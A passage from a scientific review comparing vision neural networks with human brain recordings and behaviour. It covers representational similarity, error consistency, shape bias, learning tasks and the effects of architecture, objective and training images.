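Comparisons with brain recordings also find that architecture matters little. The training objective seems to matter less for predicting brain responses than for predicting similarity judgments, at least between networks that learn from images alone and networks that learn from images with captions.

### Nine architectures and 62 pictures

*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well* (Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2021) compared nine convolutional networks with fMRI recordings from 24 people looking at 62 pictures of faces, objects and places. The comparison focused mainly on the inferior temporal cortex. The networks had between 8 and 201 layers and between 1.24 million and 138 million parameters. All nine had learned ImageNet's labels, so they differed in architecture and size but not in training data or objective.

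The researchers used RSA, with and without fitting. For the fitted version, they reduced each layer to the 100 patterns of activation that varied most across 3,020 natural photographs, and made a dissimilarity table from each pattern. They then looked for the weights that made the weighted sum of these tables most like the brain's table. This is less flexible than an encoding score, because all voxels in a region share the same weights. In both versions, they also weighted each network's layers to match the brain, and tested on people and pictures not used for fitting.

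The table gives the share of explainable variance (the variance not due to noise) that the nine networks accounted for on average.

| | Without fitting inside layers | With fitting inside layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 12% | 21% |
| Trained on ImageNet | about 20% | 48% |

Fitting improved the match to brain recordings much more for the trained networks than for the untrained ones. Storrs and colleagues conclude that ImageNet training produces features that are important in the brain, but in the wrong proportions.

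Before fitting within layers, 8 of the 36 pairs of trained networks differed by more than people differ from one another, but after fitting none did. Neither depth nor ImageNet accuracy predicted how well a network matched the brain. Before fitting, designs that matched the brain better with random weights also tended to match it better after training (a correlation of 0.49). This was the only trace of an architecture effect, and it disappeared after fitting.

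"Equally good" is a fairly loose standard here. It means two networks are no further apart than two people, whose fMRI data are noisy. Each test also used only 12 different pictures, which make 66 pairs. Storrs and colleagues had only one trained copy of each architecture, so some of the differences before fitting may come from the random starting weights.

After fitting, the nine networks also matched V1 equally well, and training improved the match. Without fitting, training can worsen it. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) compares networks at different points in training with fMRI data from three people who saw 720 THINGS objects. A single pass through the training images lowered the RSA match to V1 by 25% to 90%, depending on the rule for adjusting the weights. The match to object-selective cortex tended to rise slightly.

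### From 72 networks to 224

Conwell and colleagues (2021) tested a much wider range of designs in *What can 5.17 billion regression fits tell us about artificial models*, comparing 72 networks with 16 regions of the human visual system. The networks included transformers and MLP-Mixers, which also cut the image into patches but combine them with simpler operations. Having no convolution at all made very little difference to how well a network predicted the brain recordings. The training task had a clear effect, with classification and self-supervised learning giving relatively good predictions in all regions. Reweighting the features improved the predictions substantially, and the weights worked equally well for thousands of new images, so overfitting to a small set of images can't explain the gain.

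Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) then enlarged the collection to 224 networks in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases*. They compared networks that differed in only one factor. Convolutional networks predicted brain responses about as well as transformers, and networks trained on images alone did about as well as those trained on images with captions. The training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

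*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026) cites this survey, along with work on human judgments, as evidence that training data and objective often matter more than architecture. For brain recordings alone, the survey supports the claim about data better than the claim about the objective.

Mahner and colleagues took most of their own 162 networks from the same collection, and their account of it gives an idea of the matched groups it contains:

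- 64 networks of four designs, all trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories
- 25 ResNet-50s trained on the same images for different tasks, from removing noise to classifying objects
- six networks trained on standard ImageNet and six of matching design trained on ImageNet-21K
- nine vision transformers trained on one set of captioned images with three objectives

The factor with the largest effect in a survey depends partly on how much the options compared for each factor differ. Training images would look more important in a survey comparing satellite pictures with everyday photographs than in one comparing two collections of everyday photographs. Training images can also differ in number as well as kind, and using more of them doesn't improve the match on every measure. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* measures whether a network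 and a brain lean towards the same category, and equally strongly, on the same image. The 13 networks in its test of larger or captioned datasets did not match the brain any more closely.

### Captions, or the images that come with them

The best-known argument that training with captions improves the match to the brain comes from Wang, Kay and colleagues (2023). In *Better models of human high-level visual cortex*, they found that CLIP predicted responses in the Natural Scenes Dataset better than earlier vision networks did. *Brain Mapping with Dense Features* (2024) similarly reports that CLIP and SigLIP, another image-text network, predicted fMRI responses better than DINO, which learned from images alone. But CLIP learned from 400 million images, far more than most of the networks it is compared with, so its lead could come from the extra images rather than the captions.

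Wang and colleagues checked this by comparing a CLIP-style network with one trained on the same images without captions. The images came from YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million captioned photographs. According to *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the advantage of captions was smaller in this comparison and remained mainly in the extrastriate body area and the fusiform face area, which respond to bodies and faces. Captions may help there because they often describe what people in a picture are doing.

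The SLIP networks allow the same kind of check with three objectives. *SLIP* (2021) describes vision transformers of three sizes, all trained for 25 passes through YFCC15M. One version of each size was trained with SimCLR's image-only objective, another with CLIP's objective, and a third with a weighted sum of the two. Versions of the same size share an architecture and training images, so a difference in how well they predict brain recordings suggests an effect of the objective.

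Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models*, used these networks to predict fMRI responses in the ventral visual system and found no evidence that captions improved the predictions. The captions had changed the networks, though, because in *SLIP* a linear classifier performed better when trained on representations from the CLIP-trained versions than on those from the SimCLR-trained ones.

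Captions might improve brain prediction only when there are many more of them. The null result from the SLIP networks doesn't rule this out, because fifteen million images is a small set for image-text training.

Captions may also matter more outside visual cortex. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) reports recordings from 1,090 electrodes in the brains of seven young people with epilepsy while they watched films. The researchers compared the SLIP network trained with the combined objective against the one trained on images alone, using film frames from scene cuts and from the starts of spoken words. The combined objective gave better predictions at 73 electrodes for scene cuts, with an average gain of 0.024 in correlation, and at 218 electrodes for word starts, with an average gain of 0.046. Only 28 electrodes were better predicted in both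 cases. Electrodes where networks trained on both vision and language gave better predictions were clustered around the temporoparietal junction, which is not part of the ventral stream, so this result is compatible with the lack of a gain in the fMRI study.

*Monkey See, Model Knew* (Conwell, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) also tested the role of language, by comparing people with macaques, which have none. The study predicted brain responses to the same 1,000 photographs in four people and six macaques, using 13 networks trained on images alone, 10 image-text networks, and 16 language models that received only captions of the photographs. The table gives the average encoding scores.

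| | Human high-level visual cortex | Macaque inferotemporal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Images alone | 0.365 | 0.441 |
| Images and text | 0.365 | 0.415 |
| Text alone | 0.332 | 0.338 |

The networks in the first two rows learned from different images, so comparing them is not a controlled test of captions. The last row is more informative, because if a language model can predict a monkey's visual cortex, its success with human visual cortex is not by itself evidence that language has shaped human vision. Conwell and colleagues suggest that language and vision both reflect the same regularities in the world. But they also found that language models had a slight advantage in some regions when predicting the part of the human responses that macaque responses don't account for. One of those regions was the extrastriate body area, where Wang and colleagues also found an advantage for captions.

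Chen and colleagues argue that language does affect human visual cortex. They compared three ResNet-50s: CLIP's, one trained on ImageNet labels, and one trained with MoCo. They used RSA with no fitting. After they removed what the other two networks' tables could explain, CLIP's table still partly matched the brain's in all four fMRI datasets, which came from 94 people. However, the three networks in this main comparison learned from different images, so the extra match may not come from CLIP's captions.

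Their evidence from 33 stroke patients avoids part of this problem. In patients with more damage to the connection between visual cortex and a language region in the left hemisphere, visual cortex matched CLIP less well and MoCo better. The networks were the same for every patient, so differences in training images can't have produced this pattern. It suggests that the human language system influences what visual cortex represents, but it doesn't show whether CLIP came to reflect that influence through its captions or through its larger set of images.

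### Why the objective seems to matter less for the brain

Muttenthaler and colleagues' survey of similarity judgments found that the training objective had a large effect. This doesn't contradict the 2024 brain survey's result, because the two surveys compared different things. The judgment survey found large differences between ways of learning the same labels, and between contrastive learning and other self-supervised methods. The brain survey's result comes from comparing contrastive learning with and without captions, and the judgment survey has no pair of networks that differ only in that respect. When Conwell and colleagues compared a broader range of tasks in 2021, they too found that the task mattered.

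Fitting probably explains some of the remaining difference between the judgment survey and the brain surveys. In the judgment survey, the linear probe narrowed the differences between label-based objectives and made the advantage of large training sets clearer. The brain surveys rely heavily on fitted regressions; the title of an early version of the 2024 survey mentioned 1.8 billion of them. When both kinds of study use fitting, their results look more alike, and training data has the clearest effect.

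Storrs and colleagues consider unfitted scores the most informative for finding out which architectures, objectives and images produce the same mix of features as the human visual system. But they point out that fMRI distorts the proportions in which features appear in the recordings, so a network with exactly the right features could get a lower unfitted score.

The choice of layer may also matter. Odd-one-out tests normally use the late layers, where Kornblith and colleagues found the differences between label-based objectives. In Storrs and colleagues' networks, the layer that best matched inferior temporal cortex was on average 56% of the way through the network before fitting and 70% after. A brain study that picks the best-matching layer may therefore be measuring one where the objective has had little effect. This is less relevant to captions, since Kornblith and colleagues didn't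 test image-text training.

Changing the training objective can improve a network's predictions of behaviour without improving its predictions of brain activity. In their 2023 study, Conwell and colleagues also predicted people's ratings of how pictures made them feel. With architecture and images held fixed, training with captions clearly improved these predictions, but not those of brain activity. People's feelings about a picture probably depend on knowledge that captions convey and that visual cortex represents only weakly. The same may be true when people judge that a crown belongs with a throne, but this is a guess, because the ratings concerned feelings rather than similarity.

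## Errors, shape preference and learning tasks as tests of human likeness

Training again tends to change the match with people more than architecture does, both in tests of how networks recognise objects and in tests of how well they predict what people learn. Network size had no consistent effect on how well networks matched people's similarity judgments, but larger networks were better at predicting people's choices in learning tasks.

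### Error consistency

Two systems that each classify 95% of images correctly will agree on at least 90% of them, even if they never fail on the same image. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, use this example to explain why raw agreement is a poor test. Error consistency measures whether a network errs on the same images as a person more often than their accuracies alone would predict. It applies a statistic called Cohen's kappa to two lists of right and wrong answers:

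$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. For accuracies $a$ and $b$, $p_{\text{exp}} = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$.

Suppose a person and a network each get 80 of 100 images right, and 10 of their errors fall on the same images. Then both are right on 70 images and both are wrong on 10, so $p_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.80. Unrelated errors would give $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$, and

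$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.38$$

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a network and a person are equally accurate, a kappa of 0.38 means the network behaves as if it had copied the person's result on 38% of the images and answered independently on the rest.

Kappa has a lower maximum when the network and the person differ in accuracy. A network that gets 95 of the 100 images right can't score above 0.35 against the same person, even if all five of its errors are on images the person also got wrong. A network can therefore look less human simply because it is more accurate. Kappa also ignores which wrong answer the network or person gave, so calling a cat a dog counts the same as calling it a truck.

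### Distorted images and the amount of training data

People make few mistakes on clear photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues used 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with added noise or reduced contrast. In a laboratory, 90 people made 85,120 choices among 16 categories such as dog, chair and airplane. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds. The researchers gave the same images to 52 networks that varied in objective, architecture and number of training images.

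The best networks matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the image sets, but people's errors were still much more like other people's than like any network's. On 12 of the sets, more accurate networks did not make more human-like errors. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images and images with conflicting shape and texture), a network's accuracy almost perfectly predicted how human-like its errors were, and networks trained on large datasets were more accurate and made more human-like errors.

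Geirhos and colleagues found that a larger training set improved accuracy more than a more advanced architecture did. Standard convolutional networks trained on 14 to 940 million images were more accurate than a small vision transformer trained on one million. Transformers were still more accurate than convolutional networks in a regression that controlled for dataset size and training objective.

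The amount of training data doesn't fully explain error consistency with humans. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was very accurate but had poor error consistency, while CLIP, trained on 400 million, had the best error consistency among the networks with large training sets. Noisy Student learned from labels that another network had generated, so the quality of the labels may have mattered. But a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with labels from CLIP did no better on distorted images than an ordinary ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's own objective did poorly, and Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the effect of this objective depends on the architecture.

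Most networks made errors on the same images, whatever their architecture or objective. Two ResNet-50s trained on different versions of ImageNet, one repainted in the style of artworks, agreed less on which images they got wrong than a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16 trained on the same version. This is direct evidence that training images can affect errors more than architecture does. The size of these effects calls for some caution, because *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* attributes part of the low agreement between people and networks to differences in accuracy, and the very high agreement between networks to biases in how their answers are read out.

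### Shape against texture

When an image combines the shape of a knife with the texture of elephant skin, people usually call it a knife, while networks trained on ImageNet usually call it an elephant. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) investigated why they differ. It used 1,200 such images, which an algorithm had made by combining the content of one picture with the style of another.

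*Shape bias* is the share of answers naming the shape, out of all answers that name either the shape or the texture. A standard ResNet-50 named the correct shape for 11.7% of the images and the correct texture for 48.4%, so its shape bias was $11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 19.5\%$. People's shape bias is about 96%.

Changes to the training recipe had the largest effect. Hermann and colleagues made several such changes, one after another, to how a ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet.

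| Cumulative change | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Distort colours | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Add noise | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Keep at least 64% of the picture when cropping | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Alter 75% of images instead of 50% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Train three times as long | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Cropping matters because a standard crop can keep as little as 8% of a picture, which is enough to show a cat's fur but not its outline. Hermann and colleagues describe these results as an effect of data because augmentation changes the network's input, but the underlying photographs were the same throughout.

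The training objective had a smaller effect. Among ResNet-50s trained without labels, shape bias ranged from 14.4% to 37.0%, with SimCLR the highest. But a ResNet-50 trained on labels with SimCLR's augmentation scored 40.4%, so SimCLR's advantage over ordinary label training probably came from its augmentation. Geirhos and colleagues found that augmentation probably also explained SimCLR's higher accuracy on distorted images.

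The most controlled test of architecture compared a ResNet-50 with a version in which attention, the operation that transformers use to combine patches, replaced every convolution. Shape bias was 23.2% with convolution and 20.2% with attention. Other design differences had a larger effect. With standard cropping, VGG-16 scored 11.2% and AlexNet 28.2%, a gap not much smaller than the range across self-supervised objectives. The evidence clearly shows that augmentation affects shape bias most, but it doesn't show that the objective matters far more than architecture.

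A network that prefers texture can still contain information about shape. Hermann and colleagues trained a linear classifier on AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and it identified the shape in 77.9% of the conflicting images and the texture in 65.6%. As with the linear probes for similarity judgments, the network contained the information but used it too little in its own answers.

### Where networks stood in 2025 and 2026

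Accuracy on distorted images no longer separates people from the best networks. *LAION-C* (2025) introduced new distortions to make the task harder, and the best networks matched or beat people on most of them. Error consistency still shows a gap between people and networks. The table gives scores from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) for the 17 image sets from 2021.

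| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |
| ViT-22B | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, blurred images | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |

Researchers who repurposed the text-to-image generator Imagen as a classifier suggested that learning to generate images had made it more human-like. Wolff and colleagues point out that Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. When they blurred the test images for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, it overtook Imagen in error consistency without retraining. So the generative objective isn't needed to explain Imagen's score.

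The blur resembles the loss of fine detail in human vision when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds. Part of the gap between people and networks may therefore exist because the networks receive a sharper picture. Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human level, and matching accuracy by itself allows a higher kappa.

Small differences between networks on this test mean little. Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the original 52 networks and found a real gap between people and networks, but the intervals of networks ranked next to each other overlapped. The type of distortion also affects the results. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) found that image-text networks were the most consistently human-like, while whether convolutional networks or transformers were more human-like depended on how hard the images were for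 people.

On silhouettes alone, a few models are about as consistent with people as people are with each other. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini that answered in words. Consistency between two people, measured by kappa, averaged 0.489. Four models reached that level: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493). Thirty other models, including Claude Opus 4.7 (0.329), were more accurate than people but less consistent with them than people are with each other. With only 80 images, the scores are too uncertain to show that any model surpasses human consistency.

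The commercial models' developers don't disclose enough for us to tell which part of training made the difference. Athreya and Malladi's smaller networks are more informative. Swin-T, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-S, a convolutional network, both learned from labels and both scored 0.373. Vision transformers of similar size scored 0.453 with CLIP's training and 0.441 with DINOv2's. Two networks trained to fill in hidden parts of images, BEiT and MAE, scored below 0.19, but another, EVA02-MIM, reached 0.368. The training images also differed, though, and BEiT and MAE recognised fewer than 40% of the silhouettes, which limits their kappa. Architecture may still matter despite the equal scores of Swin-T and ConvNeXt-S, because a plain vision transformer trained on labels scored only 0.218.

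The gap between networks and humans in shape bias has nearly closed. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes ResNet-50s whose training imitates how a child's vision develops. One version reached a shape bias of 83% and lost 4.3 points of accuracy. The most shape-biased version reached the human range, above every vision transformer and image-text network in the comparison. Changing the training can therefore give an old architecture a strongly human-like preference for shape.

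It is less clear how well this preference measures human-like vision. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network naming the correct shape for 8% of images and the correct texture for 2% has the same shape bias as one naming them for 80% and 20%. They also found that people agreed much less about the textures in these images than about the shapes, so people may prefer shape partly because the textures are hard to recognise. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from the background raised networks' scores, even though the object's shape stayed the same.

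One way to check a high score for shape preference is to destroy the shape and see whether accuracy falls. *The Shape of Events* (2026) does this by cutting images into a grid and shuffling the pieces. As the pieces got smaller, a network with a stronger preference for shape lost accuracy faster than the baseline, as expected if it relied on shape.

### Learning a rule from pictures

Recognition tests use categories that people already know. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) instead tested whether the representations of 86 pretrained networks could predict the choices people made while learning something new.

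In the category task, 91 people saw 120 THINGS pictures one at a time and decided which of two cartoon dinosaurs would like each one as a gift. The correct answer depended on one of three properties: how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was. Participants had to learn from feedback which property mattered. In the reward task, 82 people chose between two pictures on each of 60 trials and then saw how many points each was worth. The points, from 0 to 100, rose in proportion to one of the same three properties. No picture appeared twice, so participants couldn't succeed by memorising answers.

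To predict a person's choice on trial 30, for example, Demircan and colleagues took a network's representations of the pictures from the first 29 trials and fitted a linear model to the correct categories or rewards. They applied this model to the pictures on trial 30, then used a second regression to turn its output into a probability for each choice. The network itself never changed. The score, called McFadden's $R^2$, is

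$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{random}}}$$

where $L$ is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities given to the choices people actually made. Guessing gives each choice a probability of 0.5, which adds 0.69 to the sum. A model that always gave the person's choice a probability of 0.7 would add 0.36 each time and score about 0.49.

All but one of the 86 representations predicted participants' choices better than chance. CLIP networks took the top seven places in the category task and the top six in the reward task. They also predicted choices better than the properties the researchers used to set the correct answers did. This is possible because participants made mistakes, and a model given the correct property won't necessarily predict those mistakes.

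Across the vision and image-text networks, the score correlated with the number of training images (0.52) and the parameter count (0.48). CLIP networks also had the largest training sets, so Demircan and colleagues compared the SLIP networks, which share architectures and the same 15 million training images. At every size, networks trained with captions predicted choices better than those trained on images alone with SimCLR, and networks trained with both objectives predicted them best. Captions had not improved the same networks' predictions of activity in the ventral visual system. Captions may help with learning tasks because they convey properties such as whether something is edible, but they also give a network more information about each image, so the improvement isn't purely an effect of the objective.

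Demircan and colleagues also examined intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which a network's representations vary. They estimated it by comparing each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour should be more than twice as far away as the first for half the images if the dimensionality is 1, but for only about one in a thousand if it is 10. Networks with lower dimensionality tended to predict choices better (a correlation of −0.32), mostly because the relationship was strong among image-text networks. The 2024 brain survey found no relationship between dimensionality and brain prediction, but it used a different estimate that assumes the representations lie on a flat surface.

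The ClickMe dataset records which parts of an image people find important for recognising the object. Researchers can compare these parts with the pixels that most influence a network's answer. Networks that matched people better on ClickMe were worse at predicting people's choices in learning tasks, with a correlation of −0.48. Demircan and colleagues suggest that using the same pixels as people may conflict with representing the same meaning. The correlation shows that a network can be more human-like on one measure and less so on another, but it doesn't establish a direct conflict, since the networks also differ in training data and objective.

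### Why size matters in one test and not another

Networks that score well on the learning tasks also tend to score well on odd-one-out judgments. The two scores had a correlation of 0.54 without a linear probe and 0.61 with one. Some of this agreement arises because both tests use THINGS images and the properties in the learning tasks came from odd-one-out judgments. With a separate set of similarity judgments, the correlation was only 0.35.

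Demircan and colleagues suggest that the results on size differ because learning tasks are more demanding and so benefit more from a large network. Fitting may be another reason. The learning score depends on a fitted linear model, and Muttenthaler and colleagues' larger CLIP ResNets did better than smaller ones only after probing. Larger networks may contain more of the information people use without making it more prominent.

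The correlation of 0.48 may also reflect training data rather than size, because large networks often learn from large datasets. Separating the two would take networks of several sizes trained on the same images. Error consistency gives no clear support for an effect of size either. ViT-22B, with 22 billion parameters, scored no higher than the much smaller OpenCLIP ViT-H-14. On silhouettes, kappa rose from GPT-5 Nano (0.292) to GPT-5 Mini (0.395) and GPT-5 (0.470), but was nearly the same for Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.427), Sonnet 4.5 (0.441) and Opus 4.5 (0.431).

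## Experiments that change the training images

Training the same network from scratch on different images gives stronger evidence of how images matter than a survey of finished networks, which usually differ in other ways too. Starting from scratch matters because a network already trained on ImageNet would carry that learning over to the new images. These experiments confirm that training images affect the match with the brain, but replacing one large collection of everyday photographs with another usually changes the match only a little.

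### Photographs, satellite pictures and cells

Raugel and colleagues compared three very different sets of 10 million images: everyday photographs, satellite pictures and microscope pictures of cells. The everyday photographs came from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet. DINOv3 learns without labels, so it can use pictures that don't belong to everyday categories.

The researchers used each network's activations to predict fMRI data from the Natural Scenes Dataset and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from four people looking at THINGS photographs. MEG measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. It locates activity less precisely than fMRI but follows it from moment to moment.

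Training on every kind of image improved the encoding score, but training on everyday photographs gave the highest scores in nearly all regions, from V1 to parts of the prefrontal cortex. The differences were statistically significant, though there was only one network per kind of image.

Raugel and colleagues suggest that everyday photographs do best because they resemble what human brains are exposed to. Another possible reason is that the participants were also looking at everyday photographs during the recordings, so the satellite and cell networks had to represent pictures unlike any they had learned from. This could lower their scores regardless of what the brain had been exposed to. These networks still improved, which suggests that very different images share some useful structure, such as edges and textures. The researchers make a similar point about the early visual areas.

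### Size, and the order in which regions are matched

The other five networks in the study learned from 1.7 billion everyday images. The encoding score of the largest, which has 7 billion parameters, rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after. These scores are averages over voxels in much of the cortex, and the best voxel reached 0.45.

A separate comparison of the four smaller networks showed that size also helped.

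| Parameters | Encoding score |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

A roughly fiftyfold increase in parameters raised the average score by 0.011. The gain was largest in frontal regions and small in V1 and V2. The models all belong to one family of vision transformers, so this is an effect of size rather than architecture.

Raugel and colleagues also tested whether the network's layers follow the same order as processing in the brain. To compute the *spatial score*, they found the layer that best predicted each brain region, then correlated layer depth with the region's distance from V1. The score is positive if early layers match regions near V1 and late layers match regions further away. It was about 0.4 after training. The researchers acknowledge that distance in millimetres is only a rough guide to a region's place in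 the visual hierarchy.

The *temporal score* uses MEG in the same way. It correlates each layer's depth with the time when that layer best predicts the brain's response. The paper gives this correlation as 0.96 in one place and 0.84 in another, but either value means early layers match early responses and late layers match late ones. This score and the previous one were both negative at the start of training, so this order comes from learning and not just from stacking layers.

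To compare how quickly the scores develop, the researchers calculate each score's half time, the point in training at which it reaches half its final value. The half time was about 0.7% of training for the temporal score, 2% (800 million images) for the encoding score and 4% for the spatial score. For the encoding score, the half time was shortest in areas such as V1 and V2 and longest in the prefrontal cortex, and its correlation with distance from V1 was 0.91.

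The regions that the network matched late also tend to be those that expand most between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88). They have a thicker cortex, respond more slowly and contain less myelin, the substance that speeds up signals between neurons. Raugel and colleagues see a parallel with how the human brain matures. But these properties tend to change together from visual to prefrontal cortex, so the four correlations are not independent evidence. The brain recordings also came only from adults.

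The early match to V1 may depend on fitting, since *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* found the opposite trend using representational similarity analysis (RSA) without fitting.

### Six image sets and one AlexNet

In *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) ran two experiments with a slightly modified AlexNet. In one they changed the training objective and kept the images the same, and in the other they did the reverse.

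Their self-supervised objective is contrastive, like SimCLR's, but it uses five altered copies of each image and contrasts them with the 4,096 most recent images. For comparison, they trained the same architecture on ImageNet's labels, with the same images and alterations.

The brain data came from two fMRI experiments. In one, seven people saw eight items, each turned to five angles. In the other, ten people saw 72 inanimate objects. The measure combines an encoding score with RSA. The researchers fit weights for every voxel, predict its response to a picture left out of the fit, and build a dissimilarity table from the predicted responses. They then correlate this table with the one built from the measured brain responses.

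The table below shows the percentage of explainable variance that each kind of network accounted for. The occipito-temporal cortex contains the later, object-selective stages of the visual system, and its anterior part is furthest from V1.

| Pictures and objective | V1–V3 | Posterior occipito-temporal | Anterior occipito-temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated items, no labels | 88 | 84 | 94 |
| Rotated items, labels | 82 | 91 | 87 |
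| Inanimate objects, no labels | 74 | 47 | 32 |
| Inanimate objects, labels | 65 | 41 | 28 |

In 60 comparisons, the network trained on labels never matched the brain significantly better than the other network after correction for the number of tests. However, when each ImageNet picture was given the most common label among its nearest neighbours, the network trained on labels got 58.8% right, against 37.3% for the other. The brain result depends partly on the measure, since in plain RSA without fitting, training on labels gave a better match to the anterior region for rotated items.

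Konkle and Alvarez then trained six networks with the self-supervised objective on different image sets:

- ImageNet, about 1.28 million images, as the baseline
- OpenImages, about 1.74 million pictures of objects
- Places2, about 1.80 million pictures of scenes
- VGGFace2, about 3.14 million pictures of faces
- a mixture of objects, scenes and faces, with 1.28 million images per pass
- the same mixture, with 3.6 million images per pass

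Changing the training images had little effect. The correlations with the brain differed from the baseline by less than 0.044 on average, and the largest gain was 0.040. The exception was the network trained only on faces, which was clearly worse than the baseline at matching responses to rotated items in both parts of the occipito-temporal cortex. In the anterior part, it still matched responses to inanimate objects as well as the baseline did.

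Konkle and Alvarez conclude that most natural images contain the structure needed to match these brain responses. Alternatively, their tests may not have been sensitive enough to show an effect of the training images. Untrained networks did about as well as trained ones in V1–V3, which left little room for different training images to matter. For inanimate objects in the anterior region, even the ImageNet networks explained only about a third of the explainable variance. Konkle and Alvarez also raise the possibility that their fitting procedure is too flexible.

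Raugel and colleagues' clearer effect is no contradiction, because their image sets differed far more.

### EcoSet and the objects people care about

The standard version of ImageNet has 120 categories for dog breeds and none for people. *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative called EcoSet, whose categories are meant to reflect what matters to people.

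To choose the categories, they looked for English nouns that are both common and concrete. The frequencies came from film and television subtitles, and the concreteness ratings from people. "Strawberry" gets a high rating and "hope" a low one. Each noun received the index

$$0.5 \times \frac{\text{frequency}}{\text{highest frequency}} + 0.5 \times \frac{\text{concreteness}}{\text{highest concreteness}}$$

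The dataset draws its categories from the 3,500 nouns with the highest index. It includes only names at the level people normally use, such as "dog" instead of "terrier" or "animal", and only categories with at least 700 pictures. It contains about 1.5 million images in 565 categories, including man, woman and child. About 94% of the images came from the wider ImageNet database, but only 12.7% also appear in ImageNet's standard version.

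Mehrer and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, AlexNet and vNet, on each dataset. vNet has ten layers, and the area of the image that each layer responds to grows roughly as it does along the human visual system. They trained ten copies of each network per dataset, each with different random starting weights.

The comparison between the networks and people used RSA without fitting. The brain data were fMRI responses in higher visual cortex from five people who saw 1,200 natural scenes and 15 people who saw 92 objects. Other participants arranged the 92 objects on a screen by similarity. The table shows how much more variance the final layers explained after training on EcoSet, in percentage points of the explainable variance.

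| Network | Brain, scenes | Brain, objects | Similarity judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | up to 13 | up to 12 | 6.8 |
| vNet | up to 17 | up to 9 | 5.7 |

The improvements, which Mehrer and colleagues call modest but consistent, did not extend to early visual areas, where neither dataset was consistently better. Both EcoSet-trained networks also matched higher visual cortex better than the much deeper VGG-19 and DenseNet-169 pretrained on ImageNet. The deeper networks had their own training recipes, so this comparison is less well controlled.

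EcoSet and ImageNet differ in their number of categories and images per category. To rule out these differences as explanations, the researchers cut both datasets to 565 categories with matching numbers of images. vNet still matched the brain and similarity judgments better when trained on EcoSet.

The gain was largest for people and animals, even though they make up only 19% of EcoSet, compared with 39% of ImageNet, so showing a network more animals can't explain it. Mehrer and colleagues suggest that EcoSet's categories are more suitable, and that learning "dog" instead of 120 breeds may help. If it does, the benefit comes partly from the labels, which determine what the network has to learn, and not only from the photographs.

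### Why later tests of EcoSet disagree

Later comparisons have not consistently favoured EcoSet. In their survey, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that training on EcoSet gave a worse match to human similarity judgments than training on ImageNet. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* reports a further test, in which networks pick the odd one out of three pictures. Each triplet has pictures from three different categories (coarse), all from one category (fine), or two from one category and one from another (boundary). The scores below show how often a network made the same choice as most people, with the better result of each pair in bold.

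| Network | Coarse, EcoSet / ImageNet | Fine, EcoSet / ImageNet | Boundary, EcoSet / ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | **42.8%** / 38.4% | **44.4%** / 44.3% | **55.5%** / 49.8% |
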